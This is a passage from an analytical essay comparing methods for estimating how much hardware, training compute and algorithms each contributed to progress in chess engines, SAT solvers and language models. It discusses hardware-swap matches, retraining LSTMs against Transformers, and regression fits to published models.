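| 2,800 | No amount is enough | 2 | Unlimited |

If hardware became 1,000 times cheaper over the same period, it would contribute more than software at every target up to 2,750 and less at 2,775. Every row uses the same two engines and the same two computers.

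Real engines also have diminishing returns. Hippke repeatedly halved the compute of Stockfish 8 and measured how many points it lost. Grouping his halvings in threes shows the effect of the eightfold hardware gain between 2013 and 2021 at different starting points:

| Positions per move, before and after | Rating, before and after | Elo gained |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,100 | 1,903 to 2,716 | 813 |
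| 34,100 to 273,000 | 2,716 to 3,030 | 314 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 3,030 to 3,240 | 210 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3,240 to 3,302 | 62 |

The same hardware improvement adds thirteen times as many points at the top of the table as at the bottom. The individual steps are noisy, and other engines' gains shrink at different rates. Houdini 3 (2013) still gained 79 points from a doubling to about 4 million positions per move, compared with 28 for Stockfish 8.

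Diminishing returns to compute can also make its share of progress fall over time. Suppose an engine's rating, in convenient units, is ln(ln C) + t, where C is compute, t is time, and software adds a constant amount per unit of time. If compute grows exponentially so that ln C = t, the rating is ln t + t. It rises at the rate 1/t + 1, where 1/t is compute's contribution. Compute and software contribute equally at t = 1, but by t = 4 compute contributes only a fifth of the growth.

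Hippke gave this kind of explanation for his own results, in which compute's share fell from about 50% over ten years to about 22% over twenty-five. Some of that fall comes from counting hardware differently in the two comparisons. If the Stockfish comparison counted it the way the Rebel comparison does, compute's share over the shorter period would be a third using the CCRL gap or 23% using the self-play gap, and the fall would be modest or absent.

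### Fixed exchange rates between Elo and compute

Plotting an efficiency-over-time curve for chess requires converting ratings into compute. Erdil and colleagues did this for Stockfish with a single constant, under which a lead of D points equals a compute saving of e^(D/143), so every 99 points count as one doubling of efficiency. For the two versions that Hippke compared, the formula gives a 14-fold saving if the rating list puts them 379 points apart and an 83-fold saving if it puts them 631 points apart. The direct test gave a 32-fold saving. With this kind of conversion, the choice of rating list can therefore change the measured software progress by a factor of about six.

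The historical record alone divides the credit between compute and algorithms very differently from the swapped matches. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and related their ratings to the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo, and compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. The remaining 12% covers everything else, including algorithmic improvements that were independent of compute.

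But the regression is affected by collinearity, because newer programs had both better algorithms and faster machines. When Hippke kept Rebel's program the same, ten times more compute added about 120 points, half as many as in the regression. Diminishing returns might explain some of the difference, since much of the historical record comes from slow machines, where extra compute helps most. Stockfish 3, by contrast, gained 209 points per tenfold increase in compute. The swaps show that 88% is not a reliable estimate of hardware's share, but they don't give a single correct rate to replace 242.

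### Is chess representative?

Several commenters on Christiano's proposal doubted that chess would tell him much about AI. One argued that he had chosen a field of slow, steady progress because it was easy to measure. Chess engines had improved through many small tricks, whereas on some other problems a single paper had cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude.

Christiano replied that he knew of very few breakthroughs of that size on problems people already cared about. He thought machine learning was also a slow accumulation of little tricks. In his view, the main advantage of chess over image classification was that the measure of performance in chess had stayed the same, while image researchers had moved on to harder tasks. He agreed that fields differ, and saw this as a reason to study several.

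There is at least one similar experiment outside chess. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, swapped hardware for programs that solve logical satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a formula. They gave each solver 15 minutes per puzzle on a set of 200:

| Solver | Year | Puzzles solved on a 1999 computer | Puzzles solved on a 2019 computer |
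|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better overall than old solvers on the new computer, so Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The comparison between Grasp and MapleSat is more revealing, because they were almost level on the 1999 computer, which would suggest hardly any progress in 23 years, but on the 2019 computer MapleSat solved more than twice as many puzzles as Grasp. If newer software saved the same factor of compute everywhere, two solvers that tied on one machine should roughly tie on the other. Some of the difference may come from memory (128 gigabytes on the newer computer, 1.5 on the older one) or from trouble running a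 1996 program on a modern system. Fichte and colleagues also warn that other puzzles or solvers might give different results. Even so, adaptation to bigger computers seems to matter at least as much here as in chess.

### Compute hidden in the software

Another commenter raised a more serious problem for the dispute between research effort and compute. The strongest chess and Go engines use neural networks that learned by playing huge numbers of games against themselves. The Go engine KataGo can reach a strong amateur rank on a single processor core while trying only one line of play per move, a rank old engines could not reach on large computing clusters. In a swapped match, the difference would count as software progress, but nobody could have trained such a network on the machines of twenty years before.

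Christiano had already asked for this kind of learned knowledge to be left out, or at least measured. He planned to use a version of Stockfish from before August 2020, when its developers added a small neural network for evaluating positions. He did not accept that neural networks made the exercise irrelevant, because he had seen no evidence that research on them works differently from other software research.

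This objection affects only some of Hippke's results. Stockfish 8 has no neural network, so the objection does not apply to the comparisons with Kasparov and Fritz. Stockfish 13 does have one, so some of its advantage over Stockfish 3 and Rebel comes from compute that its developers used before the matches.

Leaving out neural networks does not remove all the hidden compute, because the Stockfish developers also test ordinary code changes by playing thousands of fast games on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. The 2021 processor in Hippke's list examines about 560 times as many positions per second as a 1999 Pentium III. A day of testing on the newer chip would have taken about a year and a half on the older one.

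## Retraining old architectures at several scales

For language models, the nearest equivalent of the chess experiments is to train an old architecture and a new one on the same text and measure how much more compute the old one needs to perform as well. Repeating this with larger models shows whether the compute saving stays the same or grows, as it does for a scale-dependent improvement.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT made this comparison in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They released their first results in November 2025 and later revised the paper with larger LSTMs and somewhat different numbers. They wanted to explain a widely quoted estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That estimate comes from a statistical model that assumes each improvement cuts the compute needed by the same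 factor at every scale.

### Taking improvements out one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered model could reach. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

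| Newer choice | Older or simpler choice | Compute saved by the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising numbers before each layer | Normalising them after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simplified normalisation | Standard layer normalisation | 1.09× |
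| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Other common schedules | Under 1.05× |

Without AdamW, these savings multiply to about 3.55. To test whether they combine this way, the team built a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once. It needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Their explanation is that components work best with others from the same period. Replacing one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

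The size of this effect is uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from lines fitted to many training runs, while individual training curves give 2.7, much closer to 3.55. Still, multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers probably overestimates total progress.

Against an LSTM, the modern Transformer saved a factor of 7.9 at this loss. The team took estimates for three other kinds of improvement from earlier research:

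- Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, save a factor of about 2.
- Better tokenisers, the programs that split text into pieces, save up to 1.68.
- Better training data saves up to 3.

Multiplying all the factors together gives about 80, which leaves a factor of 275 of the 22,000 unexplained. Small runs don't show progress anywhere near 22,000-fold.

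### A parallel shift or a steeper line

The missing factor could come from scale-dependent improvements, which are easiest to see on a log-log plot of loss against compute. Gundlach and colleagues first subtract 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The remaining loss falls roughly along a straight line as compute grows.

An improvement that cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale moves this line to the left without changing its slope, and the horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the saving. If an improvement makes the line steeper, that distance grows as compute increases.

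In symbols, suppose the remaining loss is a · C^(−α) for the new design and b · C^(−β) for the old one, where C is training compute. Finding the compute at which the old design matches the new one gives

saving = constant × C^(α/β − 1),

where C is now the new design's compute. If α and β are equal, the exponent is zero and the saving is constant. If α is 42% larger than β, the saving grows as C^0.42, or about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

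The team trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters on a standard collection of web text, and ran the same learning-rate search for each family. They then fitted a line to each family's runs with the lowest loss for their compute, using only points above 10^16 operations.

The modern and Retro Transformers had nearly parallel lines, and so did Transformers trained with SGD and with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. The LSTM's line was less steep:

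| | At a loss of 5.3 | At a loss of 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by the Transformer | About 10^15 operations | About 3 × 10^16 operations |
| Saving over the LSTM, original version | 6.3× | 26× |
| Saving over the LSTM, revised version | 7.9× | 29× |

The other scale-dependent change is in how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that most extra compute go into making the model larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022, in the Chinchilla paper, that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so both should grow about tenfold when compute grows a hundredfold. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, a count that left out some parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

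Following a slightly wrong rule does little harm near the scale where Kaplan's team tested it, but the imbalance worsens as runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect instead of measuring it, by assuming that the Chinchilla rule is correct and that developers had followed Kaplan's. They calculated that switching rules would cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels. They also say that for many models nobody outside the companies knows which rule the developers followed, so the calculation doesn't show how much compute the mistake actually wasted.

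### From small runs to the frontier

Estimating the saving in large runs requires extending the lines far beyond the original measurements. In those measurements, the Transformer's compute rises 30-fold between the two losses, and its saving rises from 6.3 to 26, or 4.1-fold. Since 30^0.42 is about 4.1, the saving grows roughly as compute to the power 0.42. Going from 3 × 10^16 to 10^23 operations multiplies compute by another 3.3 million, which at this exponent would multiply the saving by more than 500, to a factor of about 14,000.

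A modest change in the exponent makes a large difference over this distance. If the exponent fell to 0.3 beyond the measured range, the saving at 10^23 would be about 2,400. If the Transformer's compute at the two losses stayed the same, the revised savings of 7.9 and 29 imply an exponent of 0.38 and a saving at 10^23 of about 9,000.

The paper fits its lines to many points and adds the other improvements, so its totals differ from these. It also follows the trend in compute among notable models, which is lower and flatter than the trend for the very largest:

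| Version and year | Compute | LSTM to Transformer | Corrected data balance | Other changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 725× | 3.7× | 2.6× | 6,930× |
| Original, 2025 | About 2 × 10^23 | 846× | Nearly 10× | About 2.5× | 21,400× |
| Revised, 2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 352× | 3.7× | 2.6× | 3,360× |

People quote the original result both as 6,930 and as more than 20,000. Both figures come from the same analysis, but the first stops in 2023, to match the period Ho and colleagues studied, and the second continues to 2025, when training runs were more than 15 times larger. Most of the difference comes from the growing value of changes made by 2022.

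The two scale-dependent changes make up 91% of the gain at 2025 compute levels in the original version and 88% at 2023 levels in the revised version. These percentages are shares of the total number of doublings. A 3,360-fold gain is 11.7 doublings, of which the switch to Transformers provides 8.5, the corrected data balance 1.9, and everything else 1.4.

The revised total of 3,360 is less than half the original and about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that the team set out to explain. Better data and tokenisers could account for most of the gap, because multiplying 3,360 by their estimated factors of 3 and 1.68 gives about 17,000. The team left both out of the total because the estimates are so uncertain. That was the right choice, since multiplying several uncertain factors can easily produce a rough match to 22,000.

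### Progress with no new ideas

If compute savings grow with scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, gives a hypothetical example in which everyone switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of training runs until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the 2025 scale than at the 2018 scale, a comparison with LSTMs shows a tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, even though the algorithms stayed the same after the switch.

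The exponent of 0.42 makes it possible to put a yearly rate on this. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold every year, and that a fixed Transformer starts out with a hundredfold saving over an LSTM:

| Year | Training compute | Saving over an LSTM | Saving over the same Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100× | 1× |
| 1 | 4 | 180× | 1× |
| 2 | 16 | 320× | 1× |
| 3 | 64 | 570× | 1× |
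| 4 | 256 | 1,030× | 1× |

Algorithmic efficiency grows about 1.8-fold a year when measured against the LSTM, but does not grow when measured against the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example in the original version of their paper. The compute saving of mixture-of-experts Transformers over LSTMs grew 63% a year, while their saving over ordinary Transformers stayed at a factor of 2.

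Both references are valid. The LSTM comparison measures how much compute a company would need if it had never switched to Transformers, and the Transformer comparison measures how much its current algorithms are improving. But only the second is evidence about new ideas during those four years. Effective compute also depends on the reference. For the same models, it grows about sevenfold a year in units of LSTM compute and fourfold in units of Transformer compute.

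The mistake can also distort estimates of the returns to research. If cumulative research effort doubled every year in this example, measured efficiency would rise by a factor of 2^0.84 with each doubling of effort, and an analyst using the LSTM comparison would calculate returns of 0.84. The true figure is zero, because the researchers found nothing.

By the revised estimates, the Transformer would already have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, the factor would have been about 350 with Kaplan's data balance and 1,300 with the corrected one. The larger figure is a little over ten doublings, of which about six were available as soon as the Transformer existed. The other four required larger runs and a better division of compute between model size and data. So even on the paper's own numbers, growth in compute after 2017 explains less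 than half of the Transformer's total advantage, though it explains most of the increase since then.

### Can the lines stretch that far?

Anson Ho, the lead author of the 22,000-fold estimate, accepted much of this criticism in the newsletter post for Epoch AI. He thought scale dependence helped explain why measured progress had been so fast, but he called the extrapolation heroic. The original experiments covered 10^13 to 10^18 operations, with LSTMs staying below 10^17, and the paper extended the results by about five orders of magnitude. Savings might grow with scale over some ranges but not others.

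Even the measured 26-fold saving seems to rely partly on extrapolating the fitted line. If the Transformer reached a loss of 4.4 with 3 × 10^16 operations, an LSTM needing 26 times as many would have used almost 8 × 10^17, more than any LSTM in the original experiments. The revised version has larger LSTMs, but probably not large enough to reach that number.

The design of the LSTM may matter more. The team used a single layer and enlarged it only by making it wider, while their Transformers also became deeper. The vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, or pieces of text, and the table representing it held about 19 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, but less than half of the largest Transformer's. Scaling up the LSTM therefore mostly meant enlarging this table, which could make LSTMs look worse at using compute than they are. The team chose one layer because it beat two at both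 the smallest and the largest sizes they tested. But nobody would build a single-layer LSTM for a run of 10^23 operations, and the best depth could change well before that scale.

Tuning is a related problem because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They accept that a more thorough search for good settings might narrow the gap or change the slopes. Similarly, researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until they found settings that removed most of the difference.

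Other evidence partly supports the steeper line. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs at modelling speech. For text, Ho and colleagues attributed a 60-fold compute saving to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimated a 20- to 50-fold saving at around 10^19 operations. Both are reasonably close to the 77-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues found for 2017. These comparisons make it plausible that the saving keeps growing well beyond the scale of the original experiments, but they stop about four orders of magnitude short of 10^23 operations. However, some older studies that compared architectures and optimisers found little change in slope, which suggests that new ideas do not normally make the line steeper.

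### What the experiments leave out

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same kind of text and measured how well they predicted more of it, so their experiments could not detect improvements in data. Ho's post for Epoch AI suggests that data may account for the bulk of recent progress. Companies now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and pay for examples of the tasks they care about. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, for 3% of the training compute, because BERT acted as its teacher. (The 3% leaves out the compute that went into training BERT.)

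He also pointed out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale alone cannot explain this, but better data can. The two explanations can overlap, though, since better data might also make the line steeper. In one large comparison cited by Gundlach and colleagues, most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the best one's designers claimed a factor of ten. A difference of that size would matter, but it would not account for the factor of hundreds attributed to the Transformer.

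An exchange in the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* shows how hard it is to separate the effects of data from those of algorithms. A commenter noted that Gopher, which DeepMind released in 2021, matched two public model families from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning while using roughly a tenth of the compute, and took this as evidence of better algorithms. The essay's author replied that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the advantage equally well. The advantage could also have come from unpublished methods or better tuning.

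The same commenter listed many techniques that the MIT team had not tested, most of them from recent models by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. One of them, an optimiser called Muon, may alone save a factor of 2. A member of the team answered that they had set out to explain progress from 2012 to early 2023, and that Muon, reinforcement learning and methods for handling long texts were important but came later. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it means that the 88% applies to that period and is weak evidence about progress since.

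The essay tries to allow for some of these later techniques. It multiplies three factors: the less than 1.5 that Gundlach and colleagues originally found for a group of small improvements, 3 for mixture-of-experts (raised from 2), and 2 for everything else. The product is about 9, so the essay concludes that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and its correct scaling, have probably improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. The author has never trained a language model, and the factor of 2 is a guess. The estimate excludes better data, methods for long texts and techniques that make better use of a particular chip.

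Post-training, the training done after the main run, is also missing. It includes teaching models to reason at length before they answer, which by one estimate gives the same gain as a tenfold increase in the main run's compute. But a reasoning model also uses much more compute every time it answers, so counting only training compute understates how much the method uses.

### Using the gains and finding them

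*Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of its own work, says that apparent algorithmic progress may come from growth in compute rather than many small innovations. This is plausible as a claim about using algorithms, since the "other changes" in the revised estimate amount to a factor of only 2.6, or about 17% a year over six years.

Cunningham and colleagues cite the original results as 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, and they list training compute among the possible bottlenecks on AI progress. Their extreme model, in which better algorithms stop helping unless training compute keeps up, is stronger than the experiments support. The Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 6 to 8 even in a tiny run, and better normalisation seems to help by about the same factor at every size tested. If training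 compute were fixed, the field would lose the gains that depend on scale but keep others.

Ho describes two ways a field could still make fast progress with fixed training compute. Researchers might find many improvements that work equally well at every scale, or new designs that improve even faster with scale and already have a large advantage at the scale available. He expects both to be hard, since people would otherwise have found more of them by now. Forethought concludes more cautiously that scale-dependent improvements could support an argument either for or against runaway progress, depending on the rest of the model.

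The two big changes seem to differ in whether compute helped people find them. The Transformer's advantage was visible in very small runs. It saved a factor of at least 6 in compute at 10^15 operations, far fewer than AlexNet's training took in 2012. If the measured trend continued at smaller scales, the LSTM would match it only at around 10^13 operations. So Hanson's suggestion that people hold back known algorithms until machines are large enough does not fit the Transformer well, because researchers could have measured its advantage on earlier machines if someone had thought of it.

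Retraining old architectures doesn't show how much experimental compute the Transformer's inventors needed. Counting operations also ignores how well a design suits the available chips. An LSTM reads text one token at a time, while a Transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, which suits graphics chips much better. The spread of those chips may have encouraged researchers to look for such designs.

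The corrected data balance fits the compute explanation better. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives two likely reasons why nobody corrected Kaplan's rule until 2022. The error mattered little until training runs became very large, and finding it took an expensive series of large runs. Growth in compute made the correction both more valuable and possible to discover. Reasoning training may be a similar case. Ho thinks it would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, so researchers who tried the idea in 2019 might have had good reason to drop it.

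## Statistical fits to published models

Gundlach and colleagues could only afford to retrain small models. A statistical fit avoids this limit by using published results, including those for models that cost millions of dollars to train. The analyst lists each model's size, amount of training data, release date and test score, then fits an equation that predicts the score from the other three. Newer models usually score better than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data. The equation accounts for this with a date term, which analysts call algorithmic progress.

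### From image classifiers to language models

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted about a hundred image classifiers this way. They wanted a result that, unlike the AlexNet curve, did not depend on a single accuracy target. They calculated that choosing an easy or a hard target could change the rate of progress on that curve by a factor of about ten. The choice of target rating matters in chess for the same reason.

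In their fit, an extra year adds 0.159 to a network's effective compute score, and an extra unit of the natural logarithm of training compute adds 0.154. A year therefore raises the score as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. They reported a slightly slower rate, with the compute needed for a given accuracy halving every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), or a 2.5-fold gain a year.

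The shares of credit again depended on the order in which the factors changed, as they did with hardware and software in the match between Rebel and Stockfish. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore averaged the shares over every possible order, a method from game theory called Shapley values. Between AlexNet and a later network called BiT-L, they attributed 41% of the improvement to algorithms, 47% to training compute and 12% to additional data.

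Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, adapted the method to text. This is the paper behind the 22,000-fold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. It covers about 231 language models, and measures performance by their loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. The equation is

L = E + A/(N · q_N)^α + B/(D · q_D)^β

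- L is the loss, so lower values are better.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text.
- q_N and q_D are the efficiency with which a given year's algorithms use parameters and text.
- A and B are constants that set how much loss comes from having too small a model or too little text. A is not algorithmic efficiency here, although it has the same letter. In this equation, q_N and q_D represent efficiency.
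- α and β set how quickly the loss falls as the model and the training text grow.

Both efficiencies grow exponentially, with q_N = e^(g_N · t) and q_D = e^(g_D · t), where t is the number of years since a reference date. If g_D were 0.69, the amount of text a model needs for the same effect would halve each year.

Training takes roughly 6 · N · D operations, so compute efficiency grows at the rate g_N + g_D. The fitted values are about 0.06 for parameters and 0.90 for text, which add up to 0.96. At that rate, efficiency grows 2.6-fold a year, and the compute needed halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data and reported a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

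Taken literally, these values mean that nearly all the progress came from better use of text. But resamples that gave a high growth rate for text tended to give a low one for parameters, and neither date coefficient was statistically significant on its own. Only the sum is reasonably stable. Ho writes in the Epoch AI newsletter post that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split.

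The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending the estimated rate over the period from 2014 to 2023. No comparison in the data directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Training compute grew roughly a million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for 58% of the doublings in effective compute. A Shapley calculation attributed 60 to 95% of the performance gains to larger models and more data.

### What the date stands for

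These fits attribute differences in performance to training compute and date. The data don't include research effort or experimental compute, so the date term includes the effects of both, along with those of anything else that changed over the years.

In the earlier worked example, either labour alone or experimental compute alone could explain the rise in efficiency. The published models would have the same sizes, dates and losses in both cases, so the fit would give the same date term. A large date term is therefore not evidence for research effort over experimental compute. If training compute gets 58% of the credit, the other 42% can't simply be assigned to labour, because in principle all of it could belong to experimental compute.

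On LessWrong, one reader of the computer-vision results concluded that a ban on training runs larger than the current ones would at most roughly double the time to advanced AI, because algorithms had contributed about as much as compute and researchers had developed them in many small runs. The commenter who denied that time-travel comparisons are causal models of research replied that compute's share in a breakdown of progress into algorithms and compute is only a lower bound on its real contribution, because it leaves out the compute spent on trial and error.

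The first reader answered that compute would still get cheaper under such a ban, and that people who design more efficient Transformers mostly run small experiments. This is a fair answer about the ban, but it relies on knowledge of how researchers work, not on the fit. Another participant added that a run can be small compared with the largest models and still use an enormous amount of compute, because the compute used by the largest models has grown so fast. Settling the argument would require data on experimental compute, which companies rarely publish.

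### A shift or a steeper line

The equation also assumes that progress reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, because the date term affects only the intercept of the line of loss against compute. An analyst could instead let the exponents α and β change with the date, which would make the line steeper.

Ho and colleagues tested this by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their main equation had a mean squared error of about 0.049. When only the exponents could change, the error was about 0.063, no better than that of an equation with no algorithmic progress. Allowing both kinds of change brought the error back to 0.049, but almost all the progress still came from the shift. Giving Transformers their own exponents did not improve the predictions. They concluded that changes in slope had been negligible.

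The retraining experiments found a steeper line for Transformers than for LSTMs, so the fits to published data may have missed a real change in slope. This could easily happen because training runs grew over the same years, so a saving that depends on scale would also grow steadily with the date, as in the earlier comparison of a fixed Transformer with an LSTM. A date term in the intercept can match that growth exactly without a change in slope. Distinguishing the two explanations would require data from old designs in large runs or new designs in small ones, and early researchers are unlikely to have trained language models with very large amounts of compute.

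The range of the data makes this harder. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations. The scaling laws of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams have exponents of about 0.05 and 0.3, yet Ho and colleagues found that their slopes are much more similar in the middle of this range than outside it. If researchers can barely distinguish these two laws with the data, they probably can't detect a 40% difference between the exponents of LSTMs and Transformers.

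The fit also sets E, the minimum loss, to zero because the data do not determine it well. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted E before comparing slopes. Without subtracting it, gains close to the minimum look small on a logarithmic scale, which could make the line for the best models look flatter than it is.

Inconsistent testing adds noise. By the main estimate, a year of progress lowers perplexity, a measure calculated from loss, by around 10%. In one case, splitting text into parts of words instead of whole words lowered it by about 30%, and changing how the test text is prepared can change it by another 10%.

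"Negligible" is therefore too strong. Ho now accepts that fits like this one tend to assume there is no scale dependence. If slopes did change, the date term also includes part of the benefit of larger training runs, so the fit does not separate training compute from time.

### Six times a year, or twenty

Tests of language models become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place models and tests on one scale, where a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Models that took both easy and hard tests make those tests comparable. Building the scale uses neither dates nor compute.

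They then related capability to training compute, F:

capability = k · ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To avoid collinearity between compute and date, the study estimated k only from models that shared the same algorithms and data. Three families were suitable, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and this estimate implies that about 0.3 of those units would have come with training compute held fixed.

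Because k appears in the denominator of an exponent, small changes to it make a large difference:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range or 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, average k of three families | 6× | 1 to 50 |
| k from Llama 2 only | 4× | 1 to 10 |
| k from Llama 3.1 only | 20× | 7 to 50 |
| Average k, models with the best algorithms instead of the highest capability | 9× | 3 to 40 |
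| k from all models, ignoring their dates | 2.7× | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k and the date term together, by ordinary least squares | 20× | 7 to 40 |
| Narrow bands of capability | 10× | 2 to 400 |

The estimates of 2.7 and 20 illustrate the effect of collinearity, since newer models have both more compute and better algorithms. Fitting one line through all the models without using their dates attributes both advantages to compute, which makes the estimate of k too high, at 0.22, and the estimate of progress too low. Ordinary least squares estimates k and the date term together, and gives a k of about 0.12 and much faster progress. Its interval excludes the main estimate of 6 because the interval accounts only for chance variation in the data, not for the choice of method.

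Estimating k within families is the most defensible option, but it relies on twelve models from one company. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 gives such a low value of k, and they are more suspicious of the rate it implies.

Analysts can avoid the equation by comparing models within a narrow band of capability. They take all the models in the band, pick out those that set a new record for low compute, and fit a line through them. The results are erratic because so few points remain. The band from 1.2 to 1.5 on the capability scale gives a 400-fold gain a year, while the overlapping band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives a 10-fold gain. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from this pair alone would give a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

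MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a similar method and reaches one of the highest recent estimates. It draws lines through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and finds that efficiency rose 16- to 60-fold a year, including improvements in post-training. In the 2024 data on language models, the same kind of line shows the compute needed halving every 5.9 months at GPT-2's level of performance and every 14.9 months at that of Megatron-LM, another 2019 model. The loss ranges for the two levels overlap.

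The 2024 fit is also less certain than it first looked. When the researchers counted text each time a model was trained on it, and dropped models whose number of passes they didn't know, the halving time fell from 8.4 to 3.5 months. When they assumed a single pass for those models instead, it was 9.1 months. In the conference version of the paper, Ho and colleagues gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly gains from 64-fold down to 1.5-fold. Over five years, the smaller gain would compound to a factor of about 8 and the larger to a factor of a billion. (In the table in its post, Epoch AI calls the 2-to-22-month range a 95% interval and attributes its greater width to updated data.)

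The headline estimates differ much less than these intervals suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of 3- to 4-fold a year: the 2024 fit, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a calculation from the falling prices of open models. Epoch AI's post adds a simple comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that used about the same training compute but did much better on a test of general knowledge. The improvement implies an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Efficiency has probably improved several-fold a year, but the data do not support a more precise figure.

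### When better algorithms go with larger runs

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, including Anthropic, xAI and university laboratories in 2025. If differences in algorithm quality are unrelated to the size of training runs, they only add noise. Otherwise they bias the estimated rate of progress.

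The bias is easiest to derive when training text is the only limit on performance and E is zero. Taking logarithms, the true relationship is

ln L = ln B − β · ln D − β · ρ · t − β · ε

Here ρ is the true yearly growth in efficiency, and ε is how far a developer's algorithms are above or below the average for that date. The analyst cannot observe ε and fits the equation without it.

Suppose that, among models from the same year, ε rises by s for each unit increase in ln D. The estimated exponent is then β(1 + s) instead of β, because it includes the effect of the better algorithms as well as that of the extra text.

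The date term has to make up the difference. If ln D grows by h a year, the logarithm of the loss falls by β(ρ + h) a year in total, and the fit gets this total right because ε has no trend of its own. It attributes β(1 + s)h of the fall to text, which leaves β(ρ − s · h) for the date. Dividing by the estimated exponent gives the measured rate of progress:

measured ρ = (ρ − s · h)/(1 + s)

The fit understates progress if better algorithms tend to be used in larger runs (s is positive) and overstates it if they tend to be used in smaller runs (s is negative).

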